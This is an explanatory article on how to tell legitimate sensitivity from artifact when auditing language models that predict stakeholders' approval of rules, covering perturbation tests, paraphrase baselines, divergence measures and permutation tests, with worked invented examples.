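# Telling Legitimate Sensitivity from Artifact in Stakeholder Preference Prediction

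## What does a preference predictor do, and what does perturbing it test?

A preference predictor is a model that estimates how much a person or group would approve of a statement or rule. Organisations use one when they can't ask everybody every question, for example when an AI company has to settle hundreds of small points about how its chatbot should behave. In earlier work on "virtual democracy", researchers trained conventional machine-learning models on people's choices about driverless cars, food donation and kidney exchange, then used the predicted preferences to decide new cases. Those systems worked only with a fixed set of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models remove this limit, because people can describe their views in plain words and the model can estimate their reaction to a sentence written after the survey closed.

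Such an estimate is useful because nobody has asked the people concerned, which also makes it hard to check. Auditors therefore test the predictor indirectly by making a deliberate change to the input, called a perturbation, and seeing whether the output changes. They might change the group label, reword the rule, reverse the answer options or paste in extra copies of somebody's comment. The prediction should change in response to some perturbations but not others, and much of the difficulty is in deciding which.

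### Predicting one person's approval

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and it usually starts from a short list of options. Fish and colleagues wanted to choose among all the statements anyone could write. In November 2023 they asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. GPT-4 and a voting algorithm condensed the written answers into a slate of five statements, each with a rule, a brief reason and an example. The main concerns were privacy, user control and truthfulness. The researchers then showed the slate to a new sample of 100 people, and 93 said that one of the statements captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly".

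The people in the first sample never rated those five statements. The algorithm used predicted ratings instead, and made two kinds of query to the language model. A discriminative query takes participant i and statement α and predicts u_i(α), the rating that i would give to α. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating within the set is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement may delight only one person, while setting r to the size of the set produces a lowest common denominator.

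To choose five statements that represent 100 people, the algorithm first queries for a statement that 20 people would rate highly and adds it to the slate. It then uses discriminative queries to find the 20 people who like that statement most, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the other 80. If both kinds of query worked perfectly, the slate would provably represent like-minded groups in proportion to their size.

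Fish and colleagues first tried to generate statements with a single prompt, but the results depended on the prompt's wording and the order in which it described the participants. So they generated a pool of candidate statements in several ways and used the discriminative query to choose among them. Their method therefore relies heavily on the discriminative query.

A later version of the paper tested the query with GPT-4o on a survey about abortion. Each prompt contained a participant's written answers and their ratings of four statements, with reasons, and GPT-4o had to predict their rating of a fifth on a scale from 0 to 6. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, GPT-4o's predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was still 83.3% when both ratings were of the same statement, so GPT-4o was doing more than separating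 popular statements from unpopular ones.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic debate, judges this same ability weak, especially on contested topics. Abortion is a highly contested topic, so the two assessments conflict. Part of the disagreement may come from how much information the predictor has. Each abortion prompt included a small dossier on one person, and predicting from only an age and a region is harder. Limited information also hurts the generation of compromise statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that, in simulations with ChatGPT-written personas, generated statements did significantly worse when the researchers had not tuned the model to the population.

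### How an irrelevant edit becomes an error

The 2023 guarantee assumed perfect answers. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up that keeps the title *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much of it survives when the answers are off. They let the discriminative query miss by up to β in either direction:

u_i(α) − β ≤ DISC(i, α) ≤ u_i(α) + β

The guarantee then loosens by 2β, plus δ for the generative query's error in estimating how much people like a statement. The factor of 2 arises because the predictor may underrate one statement and overrate another. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement 5 out of 6. The predictor may put their ratings at 5 − β, so the algorithm may pass over that statement until its threshold falls to 5 − β. If it then matches one of the 20 to another statement with a predicted rating of 5 − β, that person's true rating may be lower by another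 β. With β = 1 and no other errors, a group that could have had a statement they rate 5 may end up with statements they rate 3, and the guarantee still holds. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm using such queries can guarantee anything tighter.

In their simulations of 100 artificial populations, the algorithm never violated the exact standard of proportionality when the queries were perfect. It violated the standard in 45 populations when the researchers let each query misjudge people's utility by up to one point and added 15% shortfalls in how well the generative query handled support and length.

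Some edits to the prompt shouldn't change the prediction. Suppose an auditor asks the predictor for participant i's rating of statement α and gets 5, then shuffles the order of i's survey answers in the prompt and gets 3. The person and the statement are the same, so there is only one true rating, and at least one of the predictions is off by a point or more. In general, if an irrelevant edit shifts the prediction by s, then β is at least s/2 for any process that might use either prompt. The guarantee loosens by 2β, so it loosens by at least s. The auditor can work this out without knowing the true rating, which is a major advantage of the method.

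Some of these shifts are harmless. In the 2023 process, only the order of the predicted ratings matters, so a rewording that raised every predicted rating by the same amount would not change the slate. The concern is with uneven shifts, which change only some people's predictions.

A predictor with respectable accuracy can still shift unevenly when perturbed. Boehmer and colleagues built two discriminative queries on GPT-4o, one quick and one with step-by-step reasoning, and tested both on 51 users of an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. For 84% of the users, each query gave higher average scores to comments the person had upvoted than to comments they had downvoted. But the size of each user's gap correlated at only 0.13 between the two queries. The low correlation was useful for the study, which needed one query to serve as an independent judge of slates built with the other.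 It is less reassuring for an auditor, because two sensible ways of asking the same model the same question mostly agreed on which comments a person favoured but barely agreed on how strongly. However, 51 users is a small sample.

### Predicting a group's answers

Some predictors work only at the group level. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, tests language models as "digital twins", meaning models that stand in for a person or a community. The model receives a group's demographic profile and some of the group's real past answers, and must predict the full spread of answers to a question it hasn't seen. In the Project's example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25, of whom 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and the model must predict what percentage would choose each available answer about emotional bonds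 with AI chatbots. The Project compares the prediction with real answers from Global Dialogues, its own consultations about AI. According to its research director, Zarinah Agnew, these take place every two months and draw on people from over 70 countries.

The two tasks differ in their target quantity, meaning what the prediction should estimate. Fish and colleagues predict one person's rating, while the Collective Intelligence Project predicts the distribution of a group's answers. This changes what a perturbation does. If an auditor replaces "aged 18 to 25" with "aged 65 and over" in the group-level task, the auditor is asking about different people, who may well have different views. If the auditor makes the same change in a prompt that also contains several paragraphs by a particular person, it is much less clear that the predicted rating should change.

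Groups also tend to be easier to predict than their members. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) scored chatbot responses against criteria that a crowd of about 1,000 people had written and rated, then checked the scores against new rankings. Individuals preferred the higher-scored response in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The same scores put about 75% of pairs in the right order when checked against the crowd's averaged ranking. Some of that improvement is just arithmetic, since averaging cancels out people's quirks and no single score can match two raters who disagree.

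*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 sub-studies of digital twins of individuals, with 164 outcomes, and reports underwhelming performance overall. Two of the distortions it documents are stereotyping and insufficient individuation, meaning roughly that the twins were too much like a type and too little like the actual person. A predictor can do well on group percentages and still fail in this way, because errors about individuals may cancel in the total.

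### Why auditors test relations

Fish and colleagues could hold back a rating and compare the prediction with it. The Collective Intelligence Project can do the same for any question it has already put to people. Someone auditing a predictor in daily use often can't, because the predictor is meant to cover rules nobody has voted on. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, meaning that the tester has no trusted source for the correct output for a given input.

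Their workaround is metamorphic testing, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a review of 93 studies. The tester runs the system on an original input and an altered one, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. In the survey's example, a program labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. If it does, the tester has found a problem without having decided what the right label was.

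A relation is a set R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ of acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs, and n is the number of runs compared. With two runs, an auditor applies a predictor f to an original input x and an edited input x′, and can require the output to stay the same, move in a stated direction, or move by about a stated amount. The examples below concern the rule "A chatbot may remember personal details by default", and the 12-point gap is invented.

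| Relation | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(x′) = f(x), within a tolerance | Correcting a typing error in the prompt leaves predicted approval where it was |
| Directional | f(x′) < f(x), or the reverse | Adding "and may sell them to advertisers" to the rule lowers predicted approval |
| Magnitude | f(x′) − f(x) ≈ d | If a survey finds approval 12 points lower among older people, switching the label from young to old lowers the prediction by about 12 points |

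As the film example shows, whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the target quantity. Changing "good" to "excellent" should leave the prediction unchanged if the program chooses among three labels, but should raise it if the program scores enthusiasm from 0 to 100. A change in the prediction is legitimate sensitivity when it matches a real change in the target quantity, and an artifact when the target quantity hasn't changed. If the target quantity changes but the prediction doesn't, the predictor is under-sensitive, which is easy to miss because the output stays the same.

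A broken relation is evidence of a fault only if the relation was correct in the first place. A predictor can also pass every test and still be inaccurate. If it overstates approval by ten points on every input, each of the three relations in the table can hold perfectly. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found a similar problem in nine open-weight models that generated preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's patterns held up when the researchers varied the prompt, the ordering and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). But the models disagreed widely, even about the most popular choices, so they can't all be accurate predictors of the same public.

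Other tests have found answers to be much less stable. *QSTN* (2025) reports the share of a model's survey answers that stay exactly the same when the question or answer options are edited. Across eight kinds of edit, this share ranged from 50% to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 8% to 39% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

Training such a model to ignore small edits is a seemingly natural fix that can go wrong. Researchers in image recognition tried the equivalent years ago, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed the problems it can cause.

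Tramèr and colleagues studied programs that classify handwritten digits. Changes to an image that make no difference to a human reader can flip such a program's output, a fault called excessive sensitivity. The usual defence trains the program to give the same output for every image within a certain distance of the original, measured by how much the pixels differ. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, excessive invariance, in which a small change alters what the image shows but the output stays the same. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and overly invariant programs still classified the image as a 3.

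One program came with a mathematical certificate that, for 87% of test images of digits, no change within a stated distance could shift its answer from the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues then altered images within that distance. The program's answers agreed with human readers in 60% of cases when an algorithm had made the changes, and in 12% when the researchers had made them by hand. The certificate was valid, since the program's answer stayed the same, but the alterations had changed the digit shown.

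Pixel distance doesn't track meaning. Shifting a 3 slightly across the page alters many pixels but leaves it a 3, while a few well-placed strokes make it a 5. If engineers set the protected distance short enough to exclude the nearest 5, harmless changes beyond that distance can still make the program misread the digit. If they extend the distance to cover those changes, it also covers the 5, and the program is then required to call that 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that does track meaning is as hard as solving the recognition task itself.

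The same property is more obvious in sentences. "A chatbot may remember personal details by default" differs by only one word from "A chatbot may not remember personal details by default". It shares few words with "Unless users object, an assistant can keep what they reveal about themselves", which is much closer to it in meaning. A predictor that has learned to give the same prediction after every small edit may have learned to ignore the word "not". Experiments on digits can't settle how often this happens in preference predictors, but the argument only requires a distance that fails to track meaning.

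Tramèr and colleagues suggest that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data, might reduce both faults. For a preference predictor, this would mean training on both edits that change people's answers and edits that don't, which requires someone to know which edits are which.

### One rule and four edits

An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows why it is hard to tell legitimate sensitivity from artifact. An AI company wants to know what share of Americans aged 18 to 29 would approve of the rule "A chatbot may remember personal details by default". The prompt contains the group label, the rule, the answer options "approve" and "disapprove" in that order, and 40 written submissions from a public consultation. The predictor returns 58%. An auditor then tries four edits, applying each one separately to the original prompt.

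| Edit | Change to the prompt | Predicted approval | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original prompt | 58% | – |
| New group label | "Aged 18 to 29" becomes "aged 65 and over" | 41% | −17 |
| Rewording | The rule becomes "A chatbot may store personal details unless the user objects" | 50% | −8 |
| Reversed answer options | "Disapprove" comes before "approve" | 52% | −6 |
| Ten copied submissions | Ten identical copies of one submission against the rule join the original 40 | 47% | −11 |

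The biggest number in the last column may not be the biggest fault. Older Americans may really like the rule less, in which case a drop is correct and the question is whether 17 points is too many or too few. Real people may also find "store" more sinister than "remember". The 6 points from reversing the options look like an artifact, unless survey respondents also favor whichever answer comes first and the company wants to forecast an actual survey. The ten copies could come from ten people who signed the same letter or from one person with a script, and the prompt gives no way to tell which. Before considering any of these explanations, the auditor has to check how much the predictor's answers vary between runs, because it might have returned 52% on a second run of the original prompt.

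## How do you tell a real effect from general instability?

Suppose the auditor in the invented example reruns the original prompt 20 times, and predicted approval always lands between 57% and 59%. The 17-point drop after the new group label is clearly bigger than run-to-run noise. But it still isn't evidence that age caused the drop, because the auditor also changed the prompt's wording. Some predictors change their output after any edit to the prompt. With such a predictor, approval might have dropped just as far if the auditor had reworded something unrelated to age.

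*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a flip rate, the share of answers that change, can be without a baseline. The study used 919 medical exam questions from MedQA in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) changed 14.9% of its answers when the gender words were swapped. It changed 14.1% when gender was left alone and one sentence per question was reworded, a difference well within chance. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after rewordings, but that difference was statistically significant, so only the model with the lower flip rate showed a detectable effect of gender.

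### Every edit changes the wording too

An auditor can describe older people as "aged 65 and over", "65 or older" or "in their mid-sixties or beyond". We can speak of *the* effect of age only if all these versions lead to the same prediction. Researchers in causal inference call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance, and it often fails for language models. Any swap of a group label is therefore what they call a compound treatment, which changes both the group and the wording.

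An auditor could specify the edit so exactly that only one version exists, or try many versions and show that the effect holds across them. Yang and colleagues instead average the effect over the versions they happened to use and check whether it exceeds the effect of a harmless edit, which they liken to a placebo.

Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about as much of the prompt as the targeted edit does. Software first calculates the share of the prompt's tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads) that the targeted edit changed. GPT-5.2 then rewords the original prompt, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point, and if it fails, the researchers generally keep the closest attempt that changes fewer tokens. In one patient's message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed a single token, and the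 matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

The matching is important because bigger rewordings cause more flips. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their problem at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. If an auditor compares a one-word label swap with a complete rewrite, the label will look harmless even when it isn't. Comparing a long edit with a one-word paraphrase can make a harmless edit look harmful.

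They also tried a simpler baseline, adding the same irrelevant sentence to the start of every prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This is easy to do, but it doesn't account for the size of the targeted edit. Rewriting patients' messages in hesitant or colourful language had several significant effects compared with the fixed sentence, but most disappeared when compared with matched paraphrases.

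Matching works best for short edits. Of 200 gender edits in one experiment, 196 had a paraphrase within the half-point tolerance. Of 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 had one. This limitation is acceptable for auditors who swap group labels, but less so for those who rewrite whole submissions.

### Flips, distances and directions

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the predicted answer changes after a perturbation. It is easy to understand, but it misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. For example, if a predictor's probability of "approve" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "approve", so the case doesn't count as a flip.

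Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) picks up such changes by comparing the full probabilities. Let P be the predictor's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, Q the probabilities after it, and M the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log[Q(k)/M(k)]

Each sum runs over the possible answers k. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the edit changed nothing and 1 if P and Q have no answers in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02. This calculation requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative that requires only sampling. The auditor collects many outputs before and after the edit, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tests whether the two collections differ.

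Neither the flip rate nor JSD records the direction of a change. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression coefficient, β:

Δ_i = β · d_i + ε_i

Here Δ_i is the output for case i after the targeted edit minus the output after the harmless one. The auditor sets d_i to +1 if the edit went in one direction (say, from young to old) and −1 if it went in the other, and ε_i is noise. A β far from zero means the edit pushes outputs consistently one way.

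Suppose a predictor estimates the percentage of a group that would approve of each of six rules, and counts anything above 50% as "approve". The auditor tries a new group label and a paraphrase and, for simplicity, measures the shifts from the original prompt.

| Rule | Original | Older group label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 49% (−9) | 48% (−10) |
| 2 | 53% | 45% (−8) | 60% (+7) |
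| 3 | 47% | 40% (−7) | 56% (+9) |
| 4 | 71% | 63% (−8) | 64% (−7) |
| 5 | 35% | 28% (−7) | 43% (+8) |
| 6 | 62% | 53% (−9) | 55% (−7) |
| Flips | – | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average shift | – | −8 | 0 |

The new label and the paraphrase each flip two answers, move the predictions by an average of 8 points in absolute terms, and produce an average JSD of about 0.005. But the label lowers every prediction (β = −8 points), while the paraphrase moves them up and down about equally (β = 0). An auditor who compared only flip rates would mistake the label's effect for general instability and miss that the predictor consistently forecasts lower approval among older people.

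A consistent shift can still be tiny. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one field at a time, such as gender or education, in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. One of its measures, d_z, divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary between respondents. With 100 respondents, rerunning the survey without changing any field gives a d_z of about 0.09 in either direction, so anything near that may be noise. But if a model shifts everybody by the same small amount, the variation is close to zero and d_z becomes very large. In the invented example, d_z would stay the same if every drop were a tenth of its size. The paper therefore also divides the average shift by the spread of scores among 263 real people, which puts it on the same scale as the gap between real groups.

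### What changed when researchers added a baseline

To test a measure like JSD, Yang and colleagues calculate it twice for each case, once for the targeted edit and once for the paraphrase. They subtract the second number from the first and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The flip rate gives only one number for a whole dataset, so they test it with a bootstrap. They draw cases at random with replacement, keeping each original together with its two edited versions, and recalculate the gap between the flip rates. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repeats in which the targeted edit didn't flip more answers than the paraphrase.

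They applied these tests to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose original paper reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. The new analysis used 100 patient cases and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three treatment questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models. After correcting for the number of tests, only five results were significant. None of them involved gender, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

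Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt turned out to be too weak a baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than that variation, but only two of those 14 were also significant when compared with the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other 12 may not have been significant in the second comparison because the two tests use different statistics.

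The method may find so few effects because it isn't sensitive enough to detect them. A control experiment checked this by asking the models "Is this patient male?" and then swapping the gender words, which flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on answers to the same question. The tests can therefore detect a very strong effect, but this is little evidence that they can detect moderate ones. In simulations, JSD was far better than the flip rate at detecting moderate effects.

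The clearest positive result came from a task where researchers expected bias. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.5, enough to move a model from 50% to about 38%. Yet gender swaps changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model was usually too confident for such a shift to change its choice. The effect would probably be more visible in a predictor that reports approval as a percentage, since many of its predictions are far from 0% or 100%.

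The negative results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, which tests for discrimination in important decisions about people, using 70 scenarios and 14 demographic changes. With Llama-3.1-70B, changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, a large shift, but none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing. These tests all ignored direction, so, like the flip rates in the invented example, they could miss a consistent shift in one direction. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression doesn't apply as directly here because each test compares one category with a single reference profile. The MedPerturb tests of gender also ignored direction. These results show that the labels caused no more movement than a paraphrase did, but they leave open whether the labels caused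 bias.

### When simulated people move together

The shifts for the six rules in the table may not be independent, because the same words, "aged 65 and over", appear in all six prompts. If something about that phrase lowers predictions, it may lower all of them. The sign test, which counts ups and downs, assumes independence, and so does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also gives more weight to bigger shifts. Under the sign test, six shifts would all go the same way by chance only once in 32 times, but that figure may not hold here.

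Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found a severe version of this problem in simulated surveys. They created personas with an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status, showed them customers' statements about wanting to buy sneakers or boots, and asked whether they would be interested too. They wrote many paraphrases of each statement and showed every persona all of them, so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

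They then split 50 paraphrases about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the personas preferred one half to the other. Since every sentence was about sneakers, a test with a 5% threshold should find a preference only about 5% of the time. With 50 personas, the sign test found one between 31% and 72% of the time in nine of the ten Mistral and Qwen models. (The tenth always answered "yes".) The Wilcoxon test also failed badly.

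Helm and Priebe explain the failure with a simple model, in which persona i's log-odds of saying "yes" to paraphrase j have three parts:

log-odds_ij = b_i + u_j + ε_ij

Here b_i is the persona's general inclination, u_j is the paraphrase's effect on every persona, and ε_ij is specific to that persona and paraphrase. The share of the paraphrase-related variation that comes from u_j is ρ, and estimates of it ranged from 0.09 to 0.48. If 50 personas were independent and had no real preference, about 25 would lean each way, and a split of 40 to 10 would be very unlikely. But if one half of the paraphrases happens to contain more appealing sentences, many personas lean the same way, and such a split is unsurprising. Adding personas then makes the false result look more certain.

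Their model, as printed, gives both messages the same u_j, which would cancel out of the comparison. The sneaker experiment is the better evidence because its two halves contained different sentences.

Their solution is a permutation test that treats the paraphrase, rather than the persona, as the unit of evidence:

1. For each pair of paraphrases, one per message, calculate the difference in "yes" rates, averaged over all personas.
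2. Average these differences to get the overall effect, T.
3. Flip the sign of each pair's difference at random, as if the two messages had swapped labels, and recalculate the average.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of recalculated averages at least as far from zero as T.

Each flip applies to all the personas at once, so the calculation preserves their tendency to move together. With 50 personas, this test found a false preference 2% to 8% of the time in the same nine models.

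The test needs enough paraphrases. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Even if all five differences have the same sign, the observed pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. An auditor who counts every pattern therefore needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05. Helm and Priebe sampled the patterns at random, and report some significant results with five pairs that a full count would rule out. For the same number of runs, extra paraphrases also help more than extra repetitions. With 50 personas and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots 49% of the time using 5 paraphrases with 20 repetitions each, and every time using 20 paraphrases with 5 repetitions each.

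A single paraphrase can be just as unrepresentative as the baseline for a label swap. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) observed that conventional tests often give a significant result after an irrelevant rewording. They propose comparing the edited question with a sample of questions that the user considers equivalent to the original.

### The same edit in different models

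An auditor also can't use one model's baseline for another. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of identical AI agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying a cooperative partner but both do badly if both betray. Each agent's prompt told it to maximise its long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit. Changing these instructions from a short paragraph to a bulleted list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The difference was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

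The choice of harmless edit also matters. In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported that changing the paragraph into a table moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 1 point, although the table used almost the same phrases as the bulleted list. An auditor who had tried only the table would have called GPT-5.2 stable. With DeepSeek V3.2, the table had a larger effect than the list, at 8 points.

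These results come from a game, and some of the effect comes from the agents reacting to each other. When GPT-5.2 played against simple fixed strategies instead of a copy of itself, the bulleted list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average. The table changed it by 59, so the model was much more sensitive to the table than the 1-point change between copies suggested. A predictor that answers each question once has no partner to react to, so its errors may be smaller.

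The May paper also introduces TRAILS, a taxonomy of things to vary in an audit. Design-level changes alter what the researcher is simulating, such as the model, the agents' demographics, their memory or the network that connects them. Representation-level changes present the same simulation differently, through formatting, wording, the order of instructions, the way the prompt shows past events, or the sequence of interactions. For a preference predictor, changing a stakeholder's age group is a design-level change, while putting the same profile into bullet points is a representation-level change.

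The boundary isn't always clear. TRAILS lists "Left" versus "Democrat" as a change of wording, but many people on the left aren't Democrats, so a predictor that treats the two labels identically could be wrong. On the accompanying audit card, researchers state their claim, decide which changes are relevant to it, register the changes they will test, report the results, and limit the claim accordingly. A change is relevant if human studies or established theory link it to a real-world counterpart. Sensitivity to a relevant change limits where the claim applies, while sensitivity to an irrelevant one suggests that the result depends on the simulation's design.

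Someone still has to judge whether a model's sensitivity to an attribute is appropriate, because a paraphrase baseline can't show this. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that their method detects only whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute. Where age groups really differ, a predictor that responds no more to an age label than to a paraphrase may be under-sensitive. The baseline also relies on the paraphrases keeping their meaning. If some of them change it, the predictor may be right to change its prediction, and the auditor will overestimate its general instability and may dismiss a real effect of the label.

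## When should a group label change the prediction?

Whether a prediction should change with the group label depends on whether the model is predicting a group's approval, predicting one person's opinion or helping to decide how to treat someone. A paraphrase baseline can't show whether the prediction should change.

### Predicting a group's share of approval

In group-level prediction, changing the group label means asking about different people. An auditor who treats every change in the prediction as bias will therefore penalise predictors that capture real differences between groups and reward those that miss them.

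Some attributes should still make no difference. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, devised a formal test for these. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T when the prompt gives it persona p, and let M(∅, T) be its accuracy with no persona. The test finds the irrelevant persona that does the most damage:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Rob(I, T) = min Adv(p, T), over all personas p in I

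Here I is a set of personas whose attributes are irrelevant to the task, and Rob should be zero. The researchers gave 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge to nine open-weight models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They told each model that its name was, say, Gustavo, or that its favourite colour was green. Depending on the model and the attribute, this significantly changed performance in 14% to 59% of tasks, and the worst drops were almost 30 percentage points. Picking the worst of twelve names makes a chance drop more likely to look significant, but a regression across all the irrelevant personas also found a drop on average. Bigger models were no more robust. Prompts designed to limit the influence of irrelevant attributes helped only the two largest models.

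All 27 tasks have right answers, so the test needs adapting for a preference predictor. An auditor could measure predicted approval instead of accuracy and look for the largest shift in either direction. The list of irrelevant attributes would also have to change. The name Fatima is irrelevant to an algebra problem, but it carries information about gender and religion. Those may well be related to someone's views on a rule about religious speech, so a favourite colour is a safer choice.

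Before predicting a country's answers to a survey question, the method in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) prompts a language model to choose the census attributes, such as education, religion or ethnicity, that matter most for that question. An auditor can then inspect the choice, which is harder when the model's output doesn't state it.

### Predicting a person from their own words

Now suppose the prompt contains a participant's written views on chatbots as well as their age. Age helps to predict opinions partly because it is related to other things that shape them, such as worry about privacy. If the participant has already written that they worry about privacy, their age may have little to add. Statisticians would say that the text screens off the label:

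P(approve | text, label) ≈ P(approve | text)

The table shows an invented population in which each person's text makes clear whether they worry about companies storing personal details. The rule is again "A chatbot may remember personal details by default".

| | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share who worry | 30% | 60% |
| Approval among those who worry | 20% | 20% |
| Approval among those who don't | 80% | 80% |
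| Approval in the whole group | 62% | 44% |

The last row is calculated from the others. For the younger group, it is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%. A group-level predictor's estimate should drop by 18 points when the label changes from young to old. But a predictor given a worried participant's text should return 20% with either label. If it returns 20% for the younger label and 8% for the older one, it is counting age twice, once through the worry in the text and again through the label.

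Real text is rarely this complete. If someone has written only two lines about a chatbot's tone of voice, the label should still move the prediction by nearly 18 points. Even when people do mention privacy, older people may feel more strongly about it than younger people who use the same words. If 24% of worried young people and 16% of worried old people approved, a shift of 8 points would be correct. So a large label effect is a reason for suspicion, not proof of a fault, and it is more suspicious when the text directly addresses the rule.

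The choice of scale matters here too. Suppose a participant's text is 20 times as likely to come from someone who disapproves as from someone who approves, whatever their age. Bayes' rule then divides the odds of approval by 20 for both groups, which lowers the probability of approval from 62% to 7.5% for the younger person and from 44% to 3.8% for the older one. The label's effect shrinks from 18 percentage points to under 4, but the younger person's odds of approving are still about twice the older person's, so the effect on the log-odds scale is unchanged. An auditor testing for screening off should look at percentage points as well as log-odds.

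*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this on real people. Nine open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted whether users of the debating website Debate.org would agree with a proposition. The study scored the predictions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to the "agree" and "disagree" answers.

| Information about the user | Average macro F1 |
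|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographic profile | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

The profile added 5.5 points on its own but only 1.3 once the model had the user's earlier stances, as we'd expect if the stances already held some of the information that made the profile useful. However, even the best score is not far above the no-information baseline, so these small models may have been bad at using either kind of information. The profiles also included political and religious ideology, which are practically opinions themselves. That probably helps explain why profiles did so well for politics and religion, while earlier stances were more useful for sports and entertainment. The stances were votes without the explanation that a consultation response would contain.

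*PrimeX* (2025), a dataset of people's opinions and the reasons behind them, has a prompt format better suited to the question. It has separate fields for a person's demographics, past answers and reasons, and researchers can leave any of them out. An auditor could keep the reasons, remove or alter the demographics, and check whether real answers justify any resulting change in the prediction.

People often feel that labels leave out something important about them. In a survey reported in *In your own words* (2026), 67% of respondents believed that their free-text description added important information about their race, and 61% believed this about their gender. Minority respondents were more likely to think so.

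### What a flip can show

*BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested labels and beliefs on a different task, predicting whether particular Americans would believe particular news claims. The study used seven models, including Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Grok-4-Fast. Some prompts contained a demographic label. Others contained two of the person's judgements of other claims, or "imputed" beliefs, the most common answers of the person's demographic group in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes.

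On average, a label alone produced worse predictions than no information. Adding a label to beliefs improved accuracy by only 0.2% to 1.2%. This small gain may not show screening off, because the imputed beliefs are group averages and already contain much of what the label would add. The imputed beliefs also predicted better than the person's own two judgements, so a small amount of individual evidence may be less useful than good data about the group. However, the reported results cover only the best-performing category of imputed beliefs, which overstates how well imputed beliefs predict in general.

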